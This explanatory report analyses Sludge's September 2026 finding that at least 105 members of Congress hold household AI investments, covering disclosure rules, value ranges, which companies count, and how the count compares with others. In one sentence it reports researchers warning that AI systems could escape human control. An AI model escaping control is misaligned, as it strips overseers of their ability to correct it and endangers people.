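# Sludge's September 2026 report on members of Congress invested in the AI industry

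## What Sludge reported

On 18 September 2026 the investigative news site Sludge reported that at least 105 members of the United States Congress have household investments in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, meaning assets held by the member, a spouse or a dependent child. Congress has 535 voting seats, so 105 members is just under a fifth. For *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (2026), David Moore and Donald Shaw searched members' financial disclosures for investments in companies that develop AI or supply its chips, cloud computing and data centers. They estimated that the members' investments were worth between $75 million and $287 million in total. The range is wide because members disclose each asset's value as a band, such as $15,001 to $50,000.

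At least 44 of the 105 members sit on committees that handle AI safety, consumer protection, semiconductors or trade with China. Most of the money is in large technology companies such as Alphabet (Google's owner), Meta (Facebook's owner) and Nvidia, which designs the chips that many AI developers use. Some households also hold shares in smaller listed companies, such as BigBear.ai, C3 AI and Tempus AI, and some have stakes in private start-ups that ordinary investors cannot buy into.

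A stock, or share, is part ownership of one company. Its price tends to rise when investors expect higher profits, so a household that owns Nvidia stock stands to gain if Nvidia sells more chips and to lose if a new export rule cuts its sales. A fund pools many people's money and invests it in many companies. A diversified fund, such as an index fund that tracks the whole US market, holds some Nvidia shares, but a rule that hurts only Nvidia affects the fund far less than the stock. A sector fund invests in one industry, such as semiconductors, so anything that hurts the industry hurts most of the fund's holdings at once.

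### The authors and the published versions

Moore and Shaw are the only staff of Sludge, a nonprofit founded in 2018 whose largest source of funding is reader subscriptions. They have covered money in politics since 2007, when they launched OpenCongress, a website for tracking bills and campaign contributions. Sludge calls its reporting nonpartisan and says it covers how "moneyed interests" shape politics. Reporters with that mission look for private money near public decisions, which is a good reason to consider their numbers separately from their framing. The numbers come from public filings, so other people can check them.

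The full list of names is behind a paywall, but the free opening gives the totals, the main companies and the committee count. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* (2026), a summary that the progressive news outlet published the same day, adds the party split and the holdings of several named members. The headline's "personally" is too strong, because the count includes assets that belong only to a spouse or child. For example, the disclosures of Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, show between $3.4 million and $8.4 million in AI stocks, all of it his wife's. Khanna has said he does not personally trade stocks, and he has pushed for a ban on stock trading by members of Congress.

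Moore and Shaw published a revised version, *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (2026), in The Nation on 15 October. They count 106 members with total holdings of $82.8 million to $325 million, about 10 percent higher at the low end and about 13 percent higher at the high end than in the first report. They do not explain the increase. Purchases after the first report cannot account for it, because the new values are as of 17 September, the day before that report came out. The number of holders on relevant committees stayed at 44. Both sets of figures are in circulation, so a total quoted without its date could come from either.

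### How the holdings are spread

Of the original 105 members, 62 are Republicans and 43 are Democrats. Common Dreams took the split to mean that AI investments "are not concentrated in either party", which is true up to a point, but a larger share of Republicans have them. *Party Breakdown*, in a spring 2026 version from the House Press Gallery, lists 218 Republicans and 214 Democrats in the House of Representatives. The Senate has 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents. About 23 percent of Republicans in Congress therefore have a household investment in AI, compared with about 17 percent of Democrats.

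The largest portfolios that Moore and Shaw describe, however, belong to Democratic households. The biggest is that of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, whose husband Paul, a venture capitalist, reported holdings worth between $28.4 million and $134.9 million in Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Tempus AI. Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, reported household investments of $8.5 million to $38 million in companies ranging from software developers to chipmakers and data-center suppliers. Gottheimer has told Sludge that a third party manages his investments and that he does not make the decisions himself.

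Those two households account for about 45 percent of the lower October total and 53 percent of the upper one. The other 104 average between $440,000 and $1.5 million each, and many must fall well below that. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, disclosed that her spouse owns a tenth of Nokturnal AI, a stake that her filing values at $1,000 or less. The headcount therefore better shows how common these investments are in Congress, while the dollar total mostly reflects the holdings of a few wealthy households. The total is also concentrated in a few companies, as Moore and Shaw found that six of them make up more than half of the value.

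The October version also names several Republicans with larger positions than Luna's. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania has up to $4.5 million in AI assets. Representative Kevin Hern of Oklahoma has what Moore and Shaw call family-related holdings of up to $3.8 million, which include Amazon and Alphabet stock and an AI-focused fund. The spouse of Representative Lisa McClain of Michigan has bought up to $515,000 of stock in four AI companies since December 2025, three of them private. Moore and Shaw point out that no law limits members' ownership of stocks, even in companies they oversee.

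### Who can advance or stop a bill

How much a member's investments could matter depends partly on the member's power over a bill, which varies widely. The House, with 435 voting members, and the Senate, with 100, must both pass the same text before it goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Most bills stall long before they reach the president, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's own research staff, describes where.

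A new bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject. Each committee receives far more bills than it can take up, and its chair, who always comes from the majority party, chooses which ones to consider. A bill the chair doesn't choose usually dies without a vote. For the others, the committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against the bill. The most important step is the markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

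A bill that clears its committee joins a list of measures the chamber may consider, and many stay on the list until the two-year Congress ends. In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which bills come up and when. They can put a bill on a fast track, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass. Otherwise they ask the Rules Committee to set terms for debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill. The majority party holds nine of that committee's thirteen seats, and the committee generally does what the leadership wants.

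The Senate gives its majority much less control than the House does. Opponents can filibuster most bills, meaning they keep talking, or threaten to, until supporters find three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 votes. A major AI bill would therefore need some support from both parties in the Senate and the goodwill of the majority's leaders in the House.

The 105 members in Sludge's count are split between two chambers, so they are too few to pass a law and, at least in the House, too few to vote one down. A Speaker or committee chair can hold a bill back by not acting on it, whether or not they own any shares. The count weights all members equally, so a newly elected member with a small stake adds as much to it as the chair of a powerful committee would.

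This is why Moore and Shaw report committee seats separately. The figure of 44 is hard to judge without knowing how many of all 535 members sit on the same committees. The October version reports that around one in five members of the key committees for AI owns shares in AI companies. The share is the same in Congress as a whole, so on this evidence members with AI investments are no more common on these committees than elsewhere. The committees include House Energy and Commerce, which deals with data privacy and with who pays for power lines to data centers, and House Judiciary, which deals with copyright and antitrust. Each has about ten members with investments in AI, worth up to $9 million on Energy and Commerce and up to $5 million on Judiciary.

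Some of the named members have influence through party posts, which help shape what a party wants but don't carry the power to put a bill to a vote. McClain chairs the House Republican Conference, which includes all House Republicans, and Hern chairs the party's House policy committee. Gottheimer's commission is drawing up AI policy for the Democrats.

### The finding and the inference

Sludge published the report two days after the House left for a seven-week campaign break without acting on AI. In *US House leaves for campaign break without action on AI, affordability*, Shutt (2026) reported the departure alongside Speaker Mike Johnson's advice that AI companies should "self-regulate". Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on keeping AI systems under control, had warned that such systems could escape human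 control and possibly cause human extinction.

Common Dreams cautiously treated the list of investors as an explanation, writing that the report "may shed some light on one potential roadblock" to legislation. Its summary also said that the whole of Congress was adjourning, but only the House had left. Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that, as of 9 September, the Senate was scheduled to stay in town for another three weeks.

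Moore and Shaw were more careful in September than in October. The free opening of their September report describes the holdings and then Congress's failure to pass a law on AI oversight, without connecting the two. The October version in The Nation opens with the same pairing but adds that lawmakers "are profiting from the AI boom", and it closes by suggesting that Congress may make its next decisions on AI with members' own portfolios in mind and not the public interest. The totals do not establish either point. They measure what households own, not what they have gained, and the article cites no votes or other decisions that would show a portfolio's influence.

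Disclosure forms list members' assets and trades, but they can't establish that these holdings explain the lack of an AI law. That would require evidence that members with AI investments acted differently from members without them, that they had the power to stop a bill at some point in the process, and that the difference had no ordinary explanation. For example, a member who distrusts regulation in general may oppose an AI bill and also own Nvidia stock, with neither fact causing the other.

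More than 100 House Democrats wrote to Johnson that week asking him to put off the recess until Congress passed AI safety legislation. Common Dreams lists Pelosi, Gottheimer and Khanna among the signers, and all three have millions of dollars of AI stocks in their households. Khanna has also backed blocking the development of superintelligent AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities, until stronger safeguards exist. These positions don't fit the simple inference that people who own AI stocks want no AI law, though the letter is weak evidence. The signers were in the minority party and could not set the schedule, so they risked little by asking, and general support for safeguards doesn't show how any of the three would vote on a particular bill that threatened the value of their shares.

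## How holdings are disclosed and added up

The holdings in Sludge's count come from two kinds of public filing. The Ethics in Government Act of 1978 requires each member of Congress to file an annual disclosure of the household's assets, debts and income. The STOCK Act of 2012 (short for Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge) added a transaction report, which members file after any purchase or sale of stock worth more than $1,000. Members don't have to give exact values in either filing, so outsiders can only work out limits on what the investments are worth.

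### The annual disclosure

Disclosures that representatives file in 2026 cover the calendar year 2025, according to the House Ethics Committee's filing guide (2026). A sitting member lists each investment that was worth more than $1,000 on 31 December or brought in more than $200 during the year, and gives a value range for it. The deadline was 15 May, but the committee can extend it by up to 90 days, so some members had until 13 August. The House Clerk then has 30 days to make the report public. A report published in mid-September may therefore show what a household owned on the previous 31 December.

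Senators file under the same law. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Financial Disclosure Instructions for Calendar Year 2023* (2024) give the same 15 May deadline and tell every filer to set up an account in the Senate's electronic system.

Share prices can change a lot between December and September, and members don't have to disclose how many shares they own. If a household's Nvidia stock was worth $40,000 at the end of December and the price then rose by half, the stock would be worth $60,000 by September, but the latest annual disclosure would still put it between $15,001 and $50,000. Moore and Shaw give their October totals as of 17 September, so they presumably updated the year-end figures with transaction reports, newer share prices or both, though they don't say which.

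Private start-ups are harder to value because their shares have no daily market price. The House guide accepts a good-faith estimate or the company's year-end book value, which is what it owns minus what it owes. Investors may pay far more than book value for a young AI company because they are mostly paying for its prospects. A member who can't make an estimate may mark the value as "not readily ascertainable" and explain why. The member can then still be counted as an investor, but the holding adds nothing to the dollar total.

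### The value ranges

The 1978 law sets ten value ranges. The lowest is "not more than $15,000", but in practice it starts at $1,001 because members can usually omit anything worth less. The House form adds an eleventh range for an asset worth over $1 million that belongs only to a spouse or dependent child.

| Value range | Upper limit divided by lower limit |
|---|---|
| $1,001 to $15,000 | 15 |
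| $15,001 to $50,000 | 3.3 |
| $50,001 to $100,000 | 2 |
| $100,001 to $250,000 | 2.5 |
| $250,001 to $500,000 | 2 |
| $500,001 to $1,000,000 | 2 |
| $1,000,001 to $5,000,000 | 5 |
| $5,000,001 to $25,000,000 | 5 |
| $25,000,001 to $50,000,000 | 2 |
| Over $50,000,000 | No upper limit |
| Over $1,000,000 (spouse or dependent child only) | No upper limit |

A representative whose husband owns $60 million of Nvidia stock may report it in the last range, "over $1,000,000", just as she would if he owned $1.1 million. She has to use the ordinary ranges if she owns the stock herself or jointly with him. The House Ethics Committee presents the spouse range as an option, so some households use the ordinary ranges for a spouse's assets too.

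An open-ended asset of this kind adds $1 million to the minimum total, but it has no upper limit to add to the maximum. Counting it as $1 million there too would make the maximum too low, and counting it as $5 million, the limit of the ordinary range, would be a guess. Strictly, a total that includes even one such asset has no maximum. Moore and Shaw's October version gives a maximum of $325 million without explaining how it treats open-ended assets. If it includes any, the true total could be higher.

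### Transaction reports

A transaction report is due 30 days after the member learns of a trade or 45 days after the trade, whichever comes first. That was still the rule in December 2026, according to ABC News' *House Republicans look to extend stock trading restrictions to president, SCOTUS* (2026). The House committee can extend the deadline for annual disclosures but not for transaction reports.

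In one example from the House guide, a broker buys stock on 9 July and tells the member on 15 July, so the report is due on 14 August. In another, the member's spouse buys the stock on 9 July and doesn't mention it until 3 September, when the report is already late because it was due on 23 August. Members are responsible for trades they didn't make or know about, and the committee suggests that they set up alerts or check their account statements every month.

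Members of Congress don't have to file transaction reports for trades in mutual funds or exchange-traded funds. The annual disclosure names the fund but not the companies in it. A member's household could have moved a large sum into a semiconductor fund in January 2026, and the member wouldn't have to disclose it until May 2027.

### Adding up the ranges

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a small invented portfolio. A household owns three stocks, each in a different value range.

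| Holding | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia stock | $15,001 | $50,000 |
| Alphabet stock | $100,001 | $250,000 |
| Microsoft stock | $1,000,001 | $5,000,000 |
| Total | $1,115,003 | $5,300,000 |

If the member filled in the form correctly, the portfolio was worth between $1,115,003 and $5.3 million on the reporting date. The ranges don't show where between those limits the value fell. The midpoint, about $3.2 million, is not a best estimate, because there is no reason to expect assets to sit in the middle of their ranges. If the stocks were worth $40,000, $110,000 and $1.2 million, for example, the portfolio would be worth $1.35 million, less than half the midpoint.

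The Microsoft stock accounts for about 96 percent of the gap between the minimum and maximum totals, so knowing the exact values of the other two holdings would barely narrow it. If the Microsoft stock belonged only to a spouse and the member marked it as "over $1,000,000", the minimum total would stay almost the same, but there would be no maximum.

Moore and Shaw added up hundreds of holdings, so the true total is very unlikely to equal the minimum or the maximum. It would equal the minimum only if every asset were worth the lowest value in its range. Where the total falls between the two depends mostly on a few very large holdings.

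### The Pelosi household and everyone else

The Pelosi household has the largest of those holdings, with a reported range of $28.4 million to $134.9 million. The low end is about 34 percent of the October minimum for all of Congress, and the high end is 41.5 percent of the maximum. An exact value for this one portfolio would narrow the range for Congress by 44 percent.

The Pelosi household's maximum is 4.75 times its minimum. Most of the money is probably in holdings reported as $1 million to $5 million or $5 million to $25 million, because the upper limit of each of those ranges is five times the lower. Moore and Shaw attribute the holdings to Paul Pelosi, but the household doesn't seem to have used the open-ended range for spouses, since six companies marked "over $1,000,000" would give a minimum of only about $6 million.

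Paul Pelosi also bought between $1.3 million and $2.6 million of Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia and Tempus AI shares in 2026. Those purchases shouldn't be added to the portfolio's value, because an up-to-date value would already include them. Moore and Shaw separately mention a stake of up to $12 million in Bloom Energy, an energy company that serves data centers.

The October total averages between $781,000 and $3.07 million for each of the 106 members. Excluding the Pelosi household lowers the average to between $518,000 and $1.81 million. Excluding Josh Gottheimer's household as well lowers it to between $440,000 and $1.5 million, so these two households roughly double the upper end of the average.

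Even the last pair of averages may be far from typical. If ten of the remaining 104 households held at least $3 million each, they would account for $30 million of the remaining $45.9 million minimum, and the other 94 would have an average minimum of about $169,000. A median, with half the households above it and half below, would better describe an ordinary holder. Calculating one requires every member's figures, and the result would still be a range.

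Figures that begin with "up to" are maximums. Rob Bresnahan's AI assets, reported as "up to $4.5 million," could be worth much less, so comparing that figure with another household's minimum would be misleading.

### Who counts as the owner

Sludge counts each household as one investor, as the disclosure law largely does. Members must report the assets of a spouse and of dependent children, meaning unmarried children under 21 who live at home and any others who are dependents for tax purposes. The form doesn't cover the assets of independent adult children, parents or siblings. Members can mark an asset as a spouse's, a child's or jointly held, but they don't have to, so readers can't always tell who owns a stock. This is another reason to avoid the word "personally", which appears in the Common Dreams headline.

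*Congressional Stock Trading by the Numbers*, a fact sheet from Campaign Legal Center, which favors tighter limits on such trading, also includes spouses and dependent children. By its count, 258 of the 533 members with public filings in 2025 had household investments in individual stocks. Sludge's 105 members would be about two in five of those 258, but the comparison is rough because the filings are from different years and Sludge included some investments other than stocks.

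Members must nearly always disclose a spouse's separate property. A member may leave out an asset only if the member has no specific knowledge of it, it does not come in any way from the member's own income or assets, and the member does not benefit from it or expect to. A member who files a joint tax return that includes the asset fails the first test. The House Ethics Committee interprets the last test very strictly, and counts a member as benefiting if the asset helps pay for a family vacation or a child's education, or if the member might inherit it.

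The Senate also has a three-part test for assets that filers may legally omit. In her *Annual Report for Calendar 2024* (2025), Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, checked a statement that she had omitted assets because they met the test. The statement doesn't identify the assets. A count based on disclosures will miss any AI stocks that a household omits this way.

A family trust holds assets for someone else's benefit, and a member whose household has an established right to those assets must normally list each one worth more than $1,000. For example, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, reported an interest of up to $500,000 in the drug-development company Zephyr AI through a family trust. She has a financial interest in the company but may not have chosen the investment.

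When a household owns only part of a trust, the House guide allows two ways to report it. The guide gives the example of a one-fifth interest in a trust that owns a $600,000 property. The member may report the household's $120,000 share, which falls in the $100,001 to $250,000 range, or report the whole $600,000, in the $500,001 to $1 million range, and note the one-fifth share in the description. A researcher who copies the ranges but skips the descriptions will overstate the household's investment when the member reports the whole value. If someone outside the household set up the trust and the household doesn't know what it holds, the member only has to name the trust and describe its general type of assets, as far as the member knows it.

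An account run by an outside manager gets no such exception. The client still owns each stock directly, so the member must list every stock above the threshold and report every trade above $1,000, including trades the manager chose. Gottheimer's investments appear to be held this way, since he has said a third party manages them. The owner of such an account is personally invested but may not have picked the stocks.

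In a blind trust, an independent manager trades without telling the owner what the trust holds. A representative needs the ethics committee's written approval to set one up and must disclose the assets that go into it. Later annual disclosures give the trust's total value and identify assets that it has sold completely or that have fallen below the reporting threshold. Researchers can therefore see what the owner put in but not what the manager bought later. Blind trusts can have only a small effect on the number of AI investors because few members have one. Campaign Legal Center counts seven in its summary, though its table seems to mark eight.

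### Late reports and unsearchable scans

In November 2026, Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, reported more than 160 trades months after the deadline and 20 days after she won a Senate seat. Greenblatt (2026), in *As Lawmakers Question Nvidia, Americans Deserve to Know Who Owns Its Stock*, put their combined value at roughly $350,000 to $1.3 million. The trades included shares of Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, as well as Boeing and Chevron. Greenblatt, who wants to ban members of Congress from owning individual stocks, doesn't include an explanation from Hageman. The delay alone doesn't show that she meant to hide the trades.

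The combined value of the trades also differs from the value of what she owns. A household that buys $20,000 of stock and later sells it for the same price has made $40,000 of trades but owns none of the stock.

Late reports can make a count too low, by leaving out a member whose household has bought its first AI stock, or too high, by keeping a member whose household has sold its last one. If the household owns other AI stocks, a late report would change only the dollar total. The "at least" in Sludge's "at least 105" allows for missing investors but not for former investors who are still on the list.

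A House member owes at least $200 once a transaction report is more than 30 days late, and several late reports can lead to further fees. The House Ethics Committee can waive the fee in extraordinary circumstances, and it keeps waiver requests and its decisions on them private. The Senate Ethics Committee also charges $200 after 30 days. But someone who knowingly and willfully falsifies or fails to file an annual disclosure can face up to a year in prison and a fine of up to $75,540.

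Greenblatt argues that the $200 late fee deters almost nobody and that the House doesn't always collect it. He cites a 2022 report in which the Office of Congressional Ethics, which investigates allegations against House members, found that the ethics committee had charged late fees inconsistently. In one case, a representative failed to report 453 transactions over three years and reportedly never received notice of a fine.

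Some filings arrive on time but are hard to read. Representatives can still file on paper, and those who do may attach brokerage statements instead of typing in each asset. Greenblatt criticizes Ro Khanna because some of his disclosures are unsearchable PDFs. To find "Nvidia" in a scanned image, a researcher has to read it line by line or use text-recognition software and correct its mistakes. Khanna, who has said that he doesn't personally trade stocks, had apparently reported 27,683 trades by 5 November 2026. A researcher would be unlikely to overlook a household with that many trades, but could easily miss some of its holdings or put one in the wrong value range. If a scan contains only one small AI investment, the researcher could leave the member out altogether.

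### From 105 to 106 members

Moore and Shaw don't explain why their count rose by one in October, but reporting delays could be the reason. A member whose household bought its first AI stock on 10 September could report it as late as 25 October, so the count for 17 September could rise as reports came in. Moore and Shaw may also have corrected a mistake, found another holding in an amended disclosure or decided to count another company.

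The extra member probably doesn't account for the whole increase in value, which was about $7.8 million at the lower end and $38 million at the upper. That member would need a portfolio nearly as large as Gottheimer's, which Moore and Shaw would probably have mentioned. Most of the increase more likely came from changes in the figures for members already on the list. The October count may also have been incomplete when The Nation published it on the 15th, because some trades made by 17 September weren't due for disclosure until 1 November.

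## What counts as an investment in the AI industry

Nobody keeps an official list of AI companies, so the count of 105 depends on which companies Moore and Shaw included. Nvidia would be on any list. Amazon is a less obvious choice, because it sells AI services but gets most of its revenue from other businesses, such as its online store. A company that makes cooling equipment for data centers is even less obvious.

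Moore and Shaw define the industry broadly to include AI developers, chipmakers, cloud infrastructure providers, data center companies and "specialized AI firms". They count both private start-ups and publicly traded companies.

### The companies in each category

Most of the categories are stages in making and running an AI system. Applied Materials sells the machines that chip factories use. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes chips that Nvidia designs. Vertiv supplies equipment for the data centers where the chips run, and Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out computing power from its data centers. Developers such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta train AI models on this kind of hardware and sell products that use them. Josh Gottheimer's household has invested at nearly every stage, since Moore and Shaw list Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC, Applied Materials and Vertiv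 among its holdings.

Specialized firms apply AI to a particular kind of work. C3 AI, for example, sells AI software to businesses. The private companies include Zephyr AI, which develops drugs, and xAI, an AI developer in which Lisa McClain's spouse bought stock.

Many companies fit more than one category. Microsoft develops AI and also runs a large cloud business, and Amazon designs some of its own chips. The overlap doesn't affect the headcount, because a household needs only one qualifying investment to be on the list.

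The October version in The Nation changes one category from "cloud infrastructure providers" to "cloud-software providers". Snowflake, whose data software runs on other companies' clouds, fits the second description better. This may only be a change in wording, but if Moore and Shaw also widened the category, that could explain some of the increase between the two versions.

### How much of each company's business is AI

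Moore and Shaw note that most large technology companies don't report all of their AI revenue separately. Their report includes figures for three companies, which depend on AI to very different degrees.

In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia made $89.0 billion of its $96.2 billion in revenue from data centers, which is the source of Sludge's "more than 92%". The share was slightly higher in the next quarter, at $107.6 billion out of $115.8 billion. Data centers also do ordinary computing, so some of this revenue may have little to do with AI, but AI is driving the growth. Fortune (2026) reported in August that large cloud companies accounted for $48.7 billion of the July quarter's data center revenue. The other $40.3 billion came from customers such as specialist AI cloud companies, governments and businesses that run their own computers.

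Microsoft and Amazon describe their AI revenue as an annual run rate, which is roughly what a business would take in over a year at its current pace of sales. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that its AI business had passed a run rate of $37 billion, and Amazon announced in July that its own had passed $25 billion. Each figure divided by four can be compared with the company's total revenue for the same quarter, which was $82.9 billion at Microsoft and $200.6 billion at Amazon, according to a July report by Fortune (2026).

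| Company and quarter | AI or data center revenue | Total revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to July 2026 | $89.0 billion | $96.2 billion | 92.5% |
| Nvidia, to October 2026 | $107.6 billion | $115.8 billion | 92.9% |
| Microsoft, to March 2026 | Over $9.25 billion | $82.9 billion | About 11% |
| Amazon, to June 2026 | Over $6.25 billion | $200.6 billion | About 3% |

Amazon also reported a run rate of more than $25 billion for its chips business. Adding the two would bring the share to about 6 percent, but some sales may be counted in both figures.

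Sludge did not adjust its dollar total for these differences, so $100,000 of Amazon stock adds as much to it as $100,000 of Nvidia stock. If Moore and Shaw had weighted each holding by AI's share of the company's revenue, the Nvidia stock would have added about $92,500 and the Amazon stock about $3,100.

That adjustment would overcorrect, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect in the future. Microsoft's AI revenue rose 123 percent in a year, while its total revenue rose 18 percent. On those figures, AI added about $5.1 billion to quarterly revenue, out of a total increase of about $12.6 billion. AI therefore accounted for about 40 percent of Microsoft's revenue growth, though it was only about 11 percent of revenue. A law that slowed the AI business could hurt the share price more than investors would expect from AI's share of revenue alone.

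Revenue also leaves out the stakes these companies own in AI developers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reported that the OpenAI investments added $207 million to Microsoft's net income in the quarter to September, after reducing it by $3.09 billion a year earlier.

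Xinhua gives no AI revenue for that quarter, and the cloud figures are a poor substitute. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.17 billion, or 36 percent of total revenue, but many customers use it for ordinary computing. A new reporting segment, "Agents and Infra", took in $76.8 billion, or 83 percent of the total. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user, so a reader could mistake the whole segment for AI, though Microsoft's AI business was taking in only about $9 billion a quarter six months earlier.

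### Borderline companies

Bloom Energy sells power systems to data centers. Moore and Shaw call it an "AI energy-infrastructure firm", but they report Paul Pelosi's stake of up to $12 million separately from his AI portfolio, which suggests they left it out of the overall total. They included Vertiv, another data center supplier, in Gottheimer's total. Adding Bloom would raise the October maximum from $325 million to about $337 million. The headcount would stay the same, because the Pelosi household is already on the list.

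Suppliers that also have customers outside the AI industry are harder to classify. Hayes (2026) reported in *NJ Rep. Kean profited from AI stocks as data center backlash grew* that Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, had bought at least $90,000 of shares in Texas Instruments, nVent and Analog Devices since April 2025. All three companies make parts that data centers need, such as power chips and cooling components, but none builds data centers. Kean's spokesperson did not respond directly when Hayes asked about the AI-related trades.

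Texas Instruments and Analog Devices also make chips for cars and factory equipment. Both would count under a literal reading of Sludge's categories, which include chipmakers, but a stricter reading would include only companies whose chips run AI models. The free part of Sludge's report doesn't say which reading Moore and Shaw used, or whether Kean is one of the 105.

Whether Tempus AI and Zephyr AI belong to the AI industry depends on whether the term covers companies that use AI to make something else. Moore and Shaw describe both as drug companies, one working on discovery and the other on development, and they include Tempus in the Pelosi household's AI portfolio. A law requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models might not apply to either company, but a change in the rules for medical data or drug approval could greatly affect both. April McClain Delaney's financial interest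 in Zephyr may therefore have little to do with the bills that Congress left unfinished in September.

Anna Paulina Luna's spouse owns a tenth of Nokturnal AI, a stake disclosed as worth $1,000 or less. That would make the whole company worth no more than $10,000, yet it is a subsidiary of a defense firm, OKSI, and the Pentagon picked it in February 2026 for a program called "Drone Dominance". The disclosed value can still be correct, because House rules accept a private company's book value, which may be almost nothing for a young business. Given how small the stake is, Luna may have disclosed more than she had to.

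A household can count as an AI investor in Sludge's report but as owning no stock in Campaign Legal Center's table, which counts stock only if it is worth more than $1,000. That table, based on filings made by November 2025, lists no stocks or funds for Luna's household. Her spouse's Nokturnal stake was too small to be included, even if her spouse already owned it then.

It's unclear whether Sludge counts Apple. Moore and Shaw don't name it in the October article or the free opening of the September report. Apple sells devices with AI features, but it makes most of its money from the devices themselves. Members' households own tens of millions of dollars of its stock, so including it could raise the total considerably.

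### Funds and ordinary investors

Sludge counts "stocks or other investments". Its public text doesn't explain how it treats funds, but Kevin Hern's total includes an AI-focused fund. It is unclear whether Sludge counted every semiconductor or technology fund.

Sludge's report almost certainly left out diversified funds. Campaign Legal Center found that 492 of the 533 members with public filings, or 92 percent, had households that owned mutual funds, exchange-traded funds or pensions. Of those households, 243 owned no individual stocks. Some of the funds hold only bonds, but any fund that tracks the US stock market owns shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet. If Moore and Shaw had counted such funds, their list would probably include most of Congress.

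Leaving these funds out means that some households on the list have less money in AI than some that aren't. For example, Sludge would count a household that owns $20,000 of Nvidia stock, but not one whose only investment is $1 million in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies. The fund puts more money into companies with higher market values, so it invests heavily in the big technology companies. Their share of the index changes daily, but even at 10 percent, the second household would have $100,000 in them, five times as much as the first has in Nvidia.

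A good reason to treat the two households differently is that the second is much less exposed to trouble at any one company. Kadoa's *Who in Washington owns and trades Nvidia stock*, a page from a data company that tracks congressional trades, notes that Nvidia's share price fell 48 percent between its October 2026 high and 20 November. That would have cut the first household's $20,000 of stock to $10,400. If Nvidia made up 8 percent of the second household's $1 million index fund, the same fall would have reduced that investment by about $38,000. The second household would have lost more dollars but less than 4 percent of its investment, and gains elsewhere in the fund could have offset the loss.

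It is fairer to compare the 105 with the 258 members whose households own individual stocks, by Campaign Legal Center's count. The 258 include 202 representatives and 56 senators, or 47 percent of the House members with filings and 56 percent of the Senate. Large technology companies are among the most widely held stocks in the country, so a household that owns a range of stocks is likely to own one of them even if nobody in it is particularly interested in AI.

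The party figures support this explanation. Republicans make up 59 percent of both the stock owners in Campaign Legal Center's count and the AI investors in Sludge's, so among stock owners, members of the two parties are about equally likely to be on Sludge's list. Republicans in Congress are more likely than Democrats to have AI investments, apparently because they are more likely to own stocks at all.

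Members also seem to invest much as other investors do. *Lawmakers invest in tech, AI, and crypto* (Werschkul, 2026) reported that seven of the eight most popular individual stocks among lawmakers were technology companies, and that this concentration mirrored the wider market. A member's portfolio would suggest a special bet on AI only if it had a much larger share in the industry than the market as a whole. Sludge's published totals can't identify such a portfolio because they don't show what else each household owns.

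### Why other counts differ

Several other organizations have published figures for lawmakers' technology investments. The numbers look inconsistent, but most of them measure something different from Sludge's.

| Source | What it measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Shaw | Households with AI investments | Published September 2026 | At least 105 members, $75 million to $287 million |
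| Kadoa | Members with reported Nvidia trades | Since January 2025 | 37 members, 192 trades |
| Revolving Door Project | Members who traded Nvidia stock | Since late 2023 | At least 50 members |
| Unusual Whales | Money in top technology stocks | Reported June 2026 | Over $270 million |
| Campaign Legal Center | Households with any individual stock | Filings in 2025 | 258 members |

Kadoa counts trades, while Sludge counts what households own. A member whose household bought Nvidia stock in 2019 and never traded it again would be in Sludge's count but not in Kadoa's. If the household instead sold all its Nvidia stock in February 2025 and had no stake in any other AI company, the member would be in Kadoa's count but not in Sludge's. A member whose household bought Nvidia stock in 2026 and kept it should be in both.

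Kadoa also covers only Nvidia and uses only transaction reports, including those for family accounts. It leaves out trades that appear only in annual disclosures or candidates' reports. Because of the reporting delay, Kadoa expected some November trades to appear as late as early January. Its count of 37 Nvidia traders is therefore a minimum, and it doesn't measure how many members own the stock.

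The Revolving Door Project, a progressive group that wants to ban officials from owning individual stocks, also counted members who traded Nvidia and found at least 50, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog group calls for ban on stock ownership by federal officials* (2026). Its count starts in late 2023, more than a year before Kadoa's, which could account for much of the difference. That longer period includes the last year of the previous Congress, so some of the 50 may have left office since. The two figures therefore don't show that 13 more members started trading Nvidia.

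Werschkul took the figure of more than $270 million from the financial data company Unusual Whales' tracker of lawmakers' top 50 holdings. About $43 million of that was in Nvidia. The total is close to the top of Sludge's September range, but the two figures cover different investments. Unusual Whales' figure covers top technology stocks, including Apple, and leaves out holdings too small to make the top 50. Sludge also counts small AI companies and private start-ups.

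Unusual Whales also gives a single amount where the disclosures give ranges, so it has to assume where in its range each holding falls. Sludge gives a wide range, which shows that uncertainty.

### Narrower and wider definitions

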